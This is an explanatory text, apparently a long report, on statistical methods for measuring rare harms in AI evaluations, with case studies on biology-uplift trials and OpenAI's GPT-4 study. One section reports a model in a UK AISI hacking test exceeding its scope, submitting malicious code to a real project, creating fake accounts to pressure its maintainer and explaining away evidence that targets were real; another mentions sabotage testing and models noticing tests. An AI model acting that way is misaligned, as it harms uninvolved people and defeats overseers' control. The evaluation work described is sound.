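Evaluators can use a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply instead of adding prompts. Kaur gives the example of an expert who spends a whole campaign trying to make a model misbehave. If such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. A fixed benchmark used to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence. If the campaigns succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, it would take five failed campaigns to provide nearly as much evidence.

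These success rates are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Evaluators would have to run the campaign against models they already know to be safe or unsafe. They would also have to count each campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the expert chooses each prompt based on the model's last answer.

#### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can alter the model so that it fails more often, then calculate how often the unaltered model would fail. This is useful because a small sample can miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. With one answer sampled per request, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers sampled per request, it gave at least one harmful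 answer to 74% of them.

They then altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, and weighted each harmful answer by

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails by sampling answers from an altered version of it and weighting each failure to correct for the alteration. A failing answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This method needed only one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers as direct counting, and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

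Reichherzer and colleagues instead exaggerate the difference between the original and fine-tuned models until the failure is common, measure its rate, and extrapolate back to the actual fine-tuned model. With about 1,000 graded answers, they could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. That is accurate enough to tell a rare failure from a very rare one, but not to show that an intervention left the rate unchanged.

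Both methods require access to either the model's weights or its full next-word probabilities, which a chatbot's public interface doesn't give. They also estimate rates for particular prompts, and small changes in wording can change those rates enormously. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia less than once in a million times, but 19% of the time for the worst of 25 rewordings.

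The same idea works for choosing what to test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on the problems that a model is most likely to get wrong, then corrects for the uneven selection. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues check risky posts more often and give each one less weight to compensate (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). Evaluators can do this without access to the model's internals, but they need a fair idea of where the failures are.

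#### Counting a more frequent precursor

A dangerous task often has several steps, and evaluators can test each one separately. Suppose an agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) fails all 40 runs of a whole task. The evaluators can say with 97.5% confidence that its chance of success is at most 8.8%. If they instead run each of four steps ten times and the agent fails every time, they can bound its chance of passing all four in a row at 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%.

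*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what clean runs can establish depends heavily on what happens after a failure. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 clean runs show that its chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same runs establish that limit for only 10 attempts.

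The calculation also assumes that the agent's chance of getting past each step is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever happened at earlier steps. If an agent that finds a way past the first step can use the same trick on the others, multiplying the four chances gives a figure that is far too low. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state this assumption, but a clean record does not test it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raise a related objection to using precursors as warnings about future models, which is that the precursor and the dangerous ability may appear at the same time.

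A precursor is also a surrogate outcome, so finding no change in it supports a claim about the rare harm only if the intervention cannot change how often the precursor leads to that harm.

#### Scoring severity

In a yes-or-no count, a harmless answer and an almost dangerous one look the same. If graders instead score danger from 0 to 10, the team may see typical scores rise from 1 to 3 even though no answer reaches 10.

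*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses graded scores to estimate the chance of extreme behaviour. The researchers might take the most extreme tenth of a model's answers, try prompts similar to those that produced them, and keep the most extreme tenth of the new answers. Three rounds of selection reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. They needed as few as 200 answers to estimate how often models produce excessively long output, and the method worked on commercial models through their ordinary interfaces.

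However, they generated the prompts mathematically and say the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method also requires a score that rises steadily towards the failure of interest. Length rises this way, but a model can go from a polite refusal to a dangerous answer with nothing in between. For the same reason, a stable average score does not show that the worst answers are as rare as before.

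### When prompts resemble one another

The rule of three and the likelihood ratio both assume that prompts are independent, so clusters of similar prompts weaken the evidence from a count of zero, just as they weaken an equivalence test. If a model responds the same way to every version of a template, 520 prompts built from 52 templates provide only 52 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.58% to almost 6%. If the clustering is milder, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 2%.

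Kaur takes a real example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five harmful answers, the share of harmful answers was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Users would need this second share because it describes the answers they receive. Even so, the 4-of-328 figure was the only harm rate with an exact count and total that Kaur found in nine developers' disclosures.

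A large and varied set of prompts can still differ from real use. Williams and colleagues had a new model answer real users' earlier conversations, then used the answers to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. For a behaviour they call calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and later found 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live product, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

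### When the grader makes mistakes

A harm rate also depends on the rule for what counts as harm. A stricter rule counts more answers as failures, which can make a category common enough to test, but it also changes what the rate measures. If the rule doesn't cover the failures that matter, a clean result provides no evidence about whether they occurred.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated check for failed conversations flagged none of 100, for which the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations, such as mishandled order confirmations. The check detected only crashes and a few fixed conditions, so the 3% bound applied only to those. For the same reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises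 readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If f is the share of harmless items that a grader wrongly flags and s is the share of harmful ones it catches, then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of items are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, and an AI grader flagged a small share of runs. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that every flagged run they reviewed by hand was a false alarm. They found no sabotage, although some models mentioned that they might be in a test. They don't state how many runs there were, so readers can't calculate how common sabotage could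 still be.

False alarms also hide real effects. Suppose an intervention halves the true rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the grader catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The measured rate then falls from 0.19% to 0.145%, a drop of about a quarter instead of a half. The effect was already hard to detect, and the smaller drop and added noise make it harder.

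Evaluators can correct for a grader's errors by rearranging the formula:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from answers that people have also labelled. For rare harms, this requires many labels. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 3,000 harmless answers and find that the grader flagged none to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. They may have to do this separately for each arm, because an intervention that changes how a model writes can also change how often the grader is wrong.

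## Checking that the test could have shown an effect

An automated check flagged none of 100 food-ordering conversations, but it could detect only crashes and a few fixed conditions. If a team had used it to compare two versions of the ordering agent, both would have scored the same even if one mishandled far more orders. Adding conversations would only have narrowed the confidence interval around a difference of zero, until the two versions passed an equivalence test at almost any margin.

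*Test sensitivity* is the ability of a test, as run, to detect an effect that evaluators know is present. A very precise test can lack this ability, so a narrow interval is not enough to support a claim of no effect.

### Why blunt tests favour claims of no effect

The idea comes from drug trials. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline that the ICH drafted, uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one.

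A lack of assay sensitivity hurts a company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo, because a good drug looks useless, but it helps a company trying to show that its new drug is no worse than an old one, because a useless drug can look just as good. The guideline warns that researchers running this second kind of trial, a non-inferiority trial, have less reason to prevent problems that shrink differences, such as patients who don't take their pills, patients who would have recovered anyway, and outcomes recorded wrongly. Errors that only add noise are less of a worry, since they widen the confidence interval and make non-inferiority harder to show.

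AI developers face similar incentives. A developer who hopes to show that an update did no harm gains nothing by looking for requests where harm would be easier to see.

Unlike a positive result, a null result does not show that the trial could detect an effect. The most direct way to check this is to add a third arm that receives a treatment already known to work. Researchers can also show that similar past trials regularly detected effects and that they ran their own trial the same way. This second approach fails for conditions such as depression, where trials of effective drugs often find no advantage over a placebo. It is also weak for AI systems, because a benchmark that distinguished between last year's models may not distinguish between newer ones.

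The guideline applies the same reasoning to safety. To show that a drug does not cause a side effect, a trial should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it.

### An intervention that should move the number

A *positive control* is an intervention that evaluators already know has an effect and run through the same test. The team with the new system prompt could add a third arm with a prompt that tells the model to answer every request. If the share of harmful answers stayed near 6%, there would be a problem with either the requests or the graders, and the unchanged share under the new prompt would not be evidence that the prompt has no effect.

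The size of the control's effect matters. If the permissive prompt raised harmful answers from 6% to 60%, the team would learn only that its test can detect a very large change. Using the permissive prompt on a random tenth of the requests would be a more useful control, because it should raise the share of harmful answers by only about 5.4 percentage points. With 200 requests per arm, a significance test would miss that rise about half the time.

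*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* found that five designs for routing text through a model's sub-networks were equivalent within a loss margin of 0.03. A linear router served as a control. Its loss was 0.033 below the best of the five, which shows that the test could detect an effect of routing about as large as the margin.

The linear router also had 5.3 times as many routing parameters, and giving one of the other designs a similar number closed about two-thirds of the gap. This comparison therefore mainly shows that the test responds to a router's size, while the study's claim is about the path the text takes. A router that assigned text to sub-networks by its position, without any learning, was a closer control. Its loss was about 0.06 higher than that of the best of the five, but the researchers trained it only once.

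### Whether the intervention arrived

A *manipulation check* tests whether the people or systems in each arm received what the experiment assigned them. Suppose a software error sends the old system prompt to both arms. The results will match closely, and the team will seem to have shown that the new prompt performs the same as the old one, even though the model never received the new prompt. The team could catch this error by logging the full text of each request.

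In studies of people, the intervention often arrives only in part. If everyone who uses a chatbot gains equally from it, then

observed difference = effect of use × (share using it in the chatbot arm − share using it in the control arm)

If 80% of the chatbot arm and 10% of the control arm use one, an effect of 10 pp shrinks to 7 pp.

Whether this counts as a fault depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to buy chatbot subscriptions for its staff wants to know the effect of offering access, so the estimate should include people who never log in. A safety evaluator who wants to know what a determined person could do with the chatbot needs the effect of using it well, which can't be inferred from a null result for access.

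### What an unchanged system does

Evaluators can measure a test's noise by running the same system twice and treating the second run as if something had changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* when studying whether a model improves by training on its own answers to maths problems. They counted the problems that Qwen3-8B started or stopped solving after this training, and put a copy without the training through the same procedure.

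With one answer per problem, the untrained copy appeared to lose nine of 200 problems and gain six, even though only the run had changed. The model was set to pick its most likely next word each time, which should give the same answer twice, but processing many requests together on a server slightly alters the arithmetic. In a separate check, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. Judging each problem by 128 answers instead of one left one apparent loss and no gains.

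Noise like this can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. If the answers to 15 of 200 problems switch between right and wrong by chance, an evaluator who counts gains and losses won't notice training that makes the model fail three problems it could solve before.

One repeat is not enough to measure the noise. Xu and colleagues examined a statistic from earlier research that counts a problem as newly within reach if the original model fails all 128 attempts and the trained one succeeds at least once. When they tested the original model again without training it, it "newly reached" 7 of 25 problems (28%), each through a single lucky answer. Requiring two successes lowered this to zero in that comparison, but the average across all 110 possible pairings of the study's 11 evaluations of the untrained model was 5.8%. One form of self-training scored 4.8%, no better than the untrained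 model. With only four evaluations, the estimated noise could have been anywhere from 2.2% to 9.8%. The extra evaluations required no additional runs, because every training run in the study began with a test of the untrained model.

The study also had a positive control, a copy of the model trained on answers from a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Of 22 problems that the original model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, this copy improved on 8 to 11 in each training run, so the test could detect improvement on such problems. The self-trained models improved on none, one or two. On the ten problems that the original never solved, the counts across all runs were 5 for the copy and 2 for the self-trained models. That could easily be chance, and Xu and colleagues make no claim about those problems.

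The control also revealed a fault in the test. The copy trained on the stronger model's answers wrote longer answers, and a length limit cut off 65.3% of them, up from 16.5%. As a result, the model that had improved the most appeared from its score to be the most damaged. Without a control that was expected to do well, the researchers might have mistaken this for a real loss of ability.

Xu and colleagues' safety check was too weak to support a claim either way. A test with ten prompts suggested that self-training made the model refuse harmful requests 10 percentage points less often. A test with fifty prompts did not confirm this, and three repeats gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. They report that any change is smaller than about 11 points, not that there was none.

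### Floors and ceilings

A test loses information when nearly everyone fails it, or nearly everyone passes, whatever the intervention. These are *floor* and *ceiling effects*. An intervention that doubles the odds of success produces very different changes depending on where the success rate starts:

| Success rate without the intervention | With the odds doubled | People needed per arm for 80% power |
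|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 130 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 510 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2,400 |

The same applies near the ceiling, where doubling the odds moves a rate of 90.5% to only 95%.

An average score can hide floor and ceiling effects. If half the items on a test are so easy that every model gets them right and the other half so hard that none does, the average is 50% and no intervention will move it. Evaluators should count the items that have the same result under every condition, including the positive control, because these make the test larger without helping it detect a change.

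Evaluators can run a small pilot to check whether the task is so hard that almost everyone fails, and make it easier before the main study if it is. They can also record partial progress to distinguish participants who almost succeeded from those who never started.

### How an imperfect judge shrinks a difference

Grading errors dilute an effect even when the same grader scores both arms equally carefully. With s again for the share of harmful answers the grader catches and f for the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, subtracting the measured rate in one arm from that in the other leaves

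observed difference = true difference × (s − f)

Statisticians call s the grader's *sensitivity*, which is separate from the sensitivity of the whole test, and 1 − f its *specificity*. The formula then becomes

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose an intervention raises the true rate of harmful answers from 20% to 30%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8. The grader would label 30% of answers harmful in the control arm and 35% in the intervention arm, because the multiplier of 0.5 shrinks the difference from 10 pp to 5 pp. Detecting the difference would take about 290 answers per arm with a perfect grader, but about 1,370 with this one.

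This dilution makes equivalence easier to claim. If the team's margin is 2 pp and its measured interval runs from −1.5 to +1.5 pp, the new prompt seems to pass. Dividing by 0.5 to correct for the grader's errors widens the interval to −3 to +3 pp, and the prompt fails. If a grader guesses at random, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the expected difference is always zero and any two systems will look equivalent in a large enough test. Evaluators should therefore convert the interval to the true scale before comparing it with the margin, and widen it further if they are unsure of the grader's error rates.

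When several causes shrink a measured effect, the fractions they leave multiply. If the share of people using a chatbot reduces an effect to 70% of its size and the grader halves what remains, an effect of 10 percentage points becomes 3.5 points.

The formula holds only if the grader makes errors at the same rates in both arms. Suppose the team's new prompt makes the model more polite, so the grader catches 60% of harmful answers in that arm instead of 90%, with no false alarms in either arm. If the new prompt also raises the true rate of harmful answers from 6% to 9%, the grader reports 5.4% in both arms. The measured difference is zero, and multiplying it by a correction factor still gives zero, so the team would need the grader's error rates for each arm separately.

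### A trial with laboratory novices

Governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills. Earlier public studies, including one by OpenAI in 2024, mostly tested written plans and information retrieval. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of practical work. Active Site, a non-profit that measures how AI affects biological skills, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

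The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two arms. The 76 people in the internet arm could use ordinary websites but no chatbots. The 77 in the chatbot arm could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five harmless laboratory tasks without instruction. The staff who judged the results did not know which arm each person was in.

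The main outcome was completing all three tasks that the researchers considered core. Four people in the chatbot arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) did so. The *risk ratio*, the chatbot arm's success rate divided by the internet arm's, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

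#### Why the main outcome was blunt

Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them, based on simulations from a pilot. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given the trial 90% power. But few people succeeded, and the rate in the internet arm was only about a third of what they had assumed. At that lower rate, they calculate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Unlike observed power, these figures are for effect sizes chosen without regard to the result. For 80% power to detect a doubling, the trial would have needed about 315 people per arm, four times as many as it had.

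Active Site explains in its summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so few people succeed and one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

How sensitive such a combined outcome is also depends on how the intervention works. Suppose people have an independent 50% chance of completing each of three tasks, so 12.5% complete all three. If help raises the chance on every task to 60%, the combined rate rises to 21.6%. Detecting that takes about 265 people per arm, fewer than the 385 needed to detect the change on a single task. If help raises the chance on only one task to 60%, the combined rate rises to 15%, which takes almost 3,000 people per arm to detect. In the trial, most of the apparent benefit was on one core task, cell culture. Success rates on the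 other two were between 12% and 18% in both arms, so better cell culture could raise the combined rate only a little.

The trial had no positive control. A third arm with a human tutor would have shown whether any kind of help could raise the completion rate within eight weeks. If the tutored novices' completion rate had also been about 6%, the tasks or the time limit would probably have explained the null result. An extra arm would have been expensive, since the trial cost $1.9 million with two.

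#### Planned and later analyses

Other outcomes in the trial had more room to show an effect:

| Analysis | Result | When chosen |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Planned, main outcome |
| Cell culture | 68.8% with chatbots, 55.3% without; one-sided p = 0.059 | Planned, secondary outcome |
| One intermediate milestone per task | Higher with chatbots on every task but one | Planned |
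| Progress through 22 smaller steps | Higher with chatbots at 21 | Exploratory |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task | Risk ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | After the results |

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (one-sided p = 0.025). The researchers had planned this analysis too, but it leaves out people who dropped out, and being given a chatbot may have influenced who stayed. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one p-value below 0.05 is not strong evidence.

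The steps are not independent, so a count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 coin tosses would be. A person who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a few capable people in one arm can raise its numbers at every step. Hong and colleagues handled this by modelling the furthest step each person reached. For each of four tasks, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% that chatbots helped people get further. These results also suggest that chatbots helped, but they are not conclusive.

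The pooled estimate comes from a Bayesian model that combines all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. The model gives an 85.5% probability that chatbots help with a typical task. The researchers built it after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is best treated as a reason to run another trial. The estimate's upper limit is 2.62, which is coincidentally the same as in the main analysis. Hong and colleagues infer from the pooled estimate that effects larger than about 2.6-fold are unlikely.

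That bound is loose compared with the effect the trial was designed to detect. The planned rise from 18.8% to 40.4% is a ratio of 2.15, which lies inside both intervals. However, the Agresti–Caffo interval for the difference is about −9 to +7 percentage points, which clearly excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points. The trial therefore ruled out that chatbots enable an additional fifth of novices to finish the core tasks, but it left open whether they double a small success rate.

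#### Whether participants used the chatbots

The intervention reached the people it was meant for. People in the chatbot arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Only two never used the models, and both left within 48 hours. Four people in the internet arm admitted to occasional use of AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

It is less clear how well participants used the chatbot. About 40% of the chatbot arm never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, which tests AI systems, points out that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. They may therefore understate what practised users could do.

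Hong and colleagues found that heavier chatbot use did not predict success at cell culture, and they take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of use and the benefit. But the odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong link is still possible. People also chose how much to use the chatbots, and if those who were struggling asked more questions, that would hide a real benefit.

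#### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts for success at all three core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | With chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
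| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial measured the success rate with chatbots more precisely than the difference they make. In the chatbot arm, 4 of 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%, so all the forecasts for that arm were too high. The full group expected chatbots to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the superforecasters expected them to double it. These forecasts are harder to reject because both figures lie inside the trial's interval for the ratio.

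The forecasters changed their views only a little. Parry and colleagues had also asked them for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

#### A large effect on digital tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect in work done on a computer, with language models from the same period. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten alternated between working with and without language models, while the other 47 worked either with or without them throughout.

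Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper's abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

The baseline rate of 5% was as low as in the laboratory trial, so a low baseline does not always hide an effect. But the effect here was much larger, and many of the novices answered a series of questions instead of producing one final success or failure.

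One of the study's eight sets of tasks showed no benefit from the models. Participants averaged 0.534 with them and 0.582 without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave both groups a research paper containing much of what the tasks required, so the models had less to add. The FDA guideline lists a similar fault in drug trials, in which patients receive another treatment that leaves less room for improvement. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants, and the models sometimes refused to help. The result is therefore weak evidence that models don't help with such tasks.

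The two studies do not contradict each other. Models may help novices answer questions without helping them much at a laboratory bench, or they may help at the bench by an amount the trial was too small to detect. The digital study makes it less likely that the laboratory result arose because novices could get nothing useful out of these models. Only a larger trial, or one with easier tasks, could distinguish between the remaining explanations.

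### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

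AISI then replayed the situation in simulation, giving the model a standard summary of what it had done so far and letting it continue. In some versions, the researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the edits did not lower the attack rate.

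How much this rules out depends on the number of runs. As a rough guide, suppose that the model attacks in 83% of runs without the edit. That is the rate in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The smallest fall that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is then:

| Runs of each version | Attack rate would have to fall from 83% to |
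|---|---|
| 20 | 44% |
| 100 | 66% |
| 500 | 76% |

A warning that prevented one attack in ten would be worth having, but detecting that effect would take about 375 runs of each version. Reporting only that the attack rate did not fall leaves open whether the warning did nothing or had a modest benefit.

The replay's starting point may also have limited the effect of a warning. The model attacked far more often in Anthropic's replays than it went out of bounds in the original runs, which suggests that it was already close to attacking when the replays began. A warning at the start of the task might work better. Three other models attacked in only 0 to 13% of Anthropic's replays, so the attack rate can change. This is a positive control for changing the model, but not for changing the wording. An explicit order to leave outside systems alone would be a better control for the wording.

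AISI's researchers also asked the model directly whether an attack would cause harm, which serves as a manipulation check. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The model had therefore taken in the information well enough to answer a question about it. But during the attacks it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The flat attack rate could mean that the model disregarded harm to a real person, or that it explained away the evidence that the person was real. To tell which, researchers would need to compare attack rates between runs in which the model accepted that the target was real and runs in which it did not.

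## Several outcomes at once and the burden of proof

The team with the new system prompt now counts harmful answers, scores how dangerous each one is, and counts refusals of harmless medical questions. Suppose it also counts harmful answers in long conversations and in other languages. Together, these five outcomes cover more of what people mean by safety, so they could support a broader claim than any one of them. But they also require five tests, and statisticians designed the usual way of handling several tests for claiming a benefit, not for ruling out a harm.

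### What a correction guards against

Every significance test can give a false positive, and the chance of getting at least one grows with the number of tests. EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), a guideline from the European drug regulator, gives the example of five independent tests that each have a 2.5% chance of a false positive, which makes the chance of at least one 12%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five tests and an overall threshold of 5%, each result has to be significant at the 1% level.

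This protects patients from a company that measures five benefits and advertises whichever looks best. But when the worry is a missed harm, the correction makes a reassuring result easier to get. A test that would detect a harm 80% of the time at the 5% level would detect it only 59% of the time at the 1% level. With 50 outcomes and a threshold of 0.1%, it would detect the harm 31% of the time. A team that treats "nothing was significant" as good news could make that result more likely by adding outcomes that the prompt can't affect.

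EMEA advises against correcting for multiple comparisons when researchers run many tests to flag possible risks, calling such correction "counterproductive for considerations of safety". It adds that a substantial difference in side effects is a concern whatever its p-value.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a company that releases a new model unless a corrected test detects harm to some group of users or type of task. In the simulation, the new model was worse for one group, by an amount a tenth larger than the company's tolerance. The company released it in 92.7% of trials when it tested only that group, and in 99.7% when it tested 32 groups. Even an uncorrected test would rarely have caught a loss so close to the tolerance. If the loss were twice the tolerance, the company would still release the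 model about 26% of the time with one group and 76% with 32.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a company that released the model only if the data showed that no group's loss exceeded the tolerance. With 32 groups, the company released the slightly harmful model in 2.6% of trials.

### Every outcome must pass

To claim that the prompt has no meaningful effect on any of the five outcomes, the team should run an equivalence test on each one at the ordinary 5% level and make the claim only if all five pass. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*, discuss its use in trials that check whether two versions of a drug behave alike in the body. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators, also uses it, counting a method as non-inferior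 only if it passes on both benchmarks.

The rule needs no correction because requiring more tests to pass can't make a false claim more likely. TOST can run two tests at 5% each for the same reason.

The price is a loss of power. If each test has an 80% chance of passing when the prompt is harmless, and the five are independent, the chance that all of them pass is

0.8⁵ = 0.33

A harmless prompt would therefore fail two times out of three. To restore the joint power to 80%, each test needs about 96% power, which takes 57% more items for equivalence and 82% more for non-inferiority. The tests lose less joint power when the outcomes rise and fall together.

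Some drug researchers have proposed making up for the loss by testing each outcome at a significance level of 6% or 7%. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) rejects this. If a prompt harmed only one outcome and the other tests were almost sure to pass, the risk of a false claim would rise to the full 6% or 7%.

The team still needs a correction when it can choose among results. Zhang and colleagues simulated a company that tested 100 harmful models and released any that passed at the 5% level. The company released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when it divided the threshold by 100. The team also needs a correction if four of its outcomes pass and it wants to claim "no effect" on those four. According to EMEA, it can make such partial claims without a correction if it ranks the outcomes in advance, tests them in that order and stops at the first failure.

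### OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological threats

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) brought the dispute over corrections into AI evaluation. The company wanted to know whether people found dangerous information more easily with GPT-4 and the internet than with the internet alone. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, which made four cells of 25 people. The experts who were given GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

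Everyone worked on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat. Graders who did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4 scored them for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and how difficult people found each task. On ten-point scales, the average gains with GPT-4 were:

| Score | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
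| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The other three measures showed no clear effect. OpenAI ran one-sided tests for each measure, task and group, with a Bonferroni correction, and found no significant differences. It concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

The write-up's text does not give the corrected threshold. If the correction divided 5% by all 50 combinations of measure, task and group, the threshold would be 0.1%. With 25 people per cell, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, the chance of detecting the same effect is about 25%.

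According to a footnote to the results, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, without a correction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, based a critique on that footnote. He argued that researchers use the Bonferroni correction to guard against fishing through many unrelated comparisons, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He also objected that 25 people per cell was a very small sample and that most of the comparisons pointed the same way.

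The objection to the correction is largely right. Someone asking whether GPT-4 helps at all should test total accuracy once, and splitting the data into dozens of tests makes a real effect easier to miss. But a single test can go uncorrected only if the researchers chose it in advance. OpenAI's study had five measures and two groups, and accuracy was one of the two measures that showed a gain. Marcus therefore called for a larger study of experts with one preregistered test.

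Marcus also pointed out that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, against 1 of 25 without it. This is weak evidence that GPT-4 helped. If the same five people would have reached that score with or without GPT-4, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17% of the time, and this was one of ten such comparisons.

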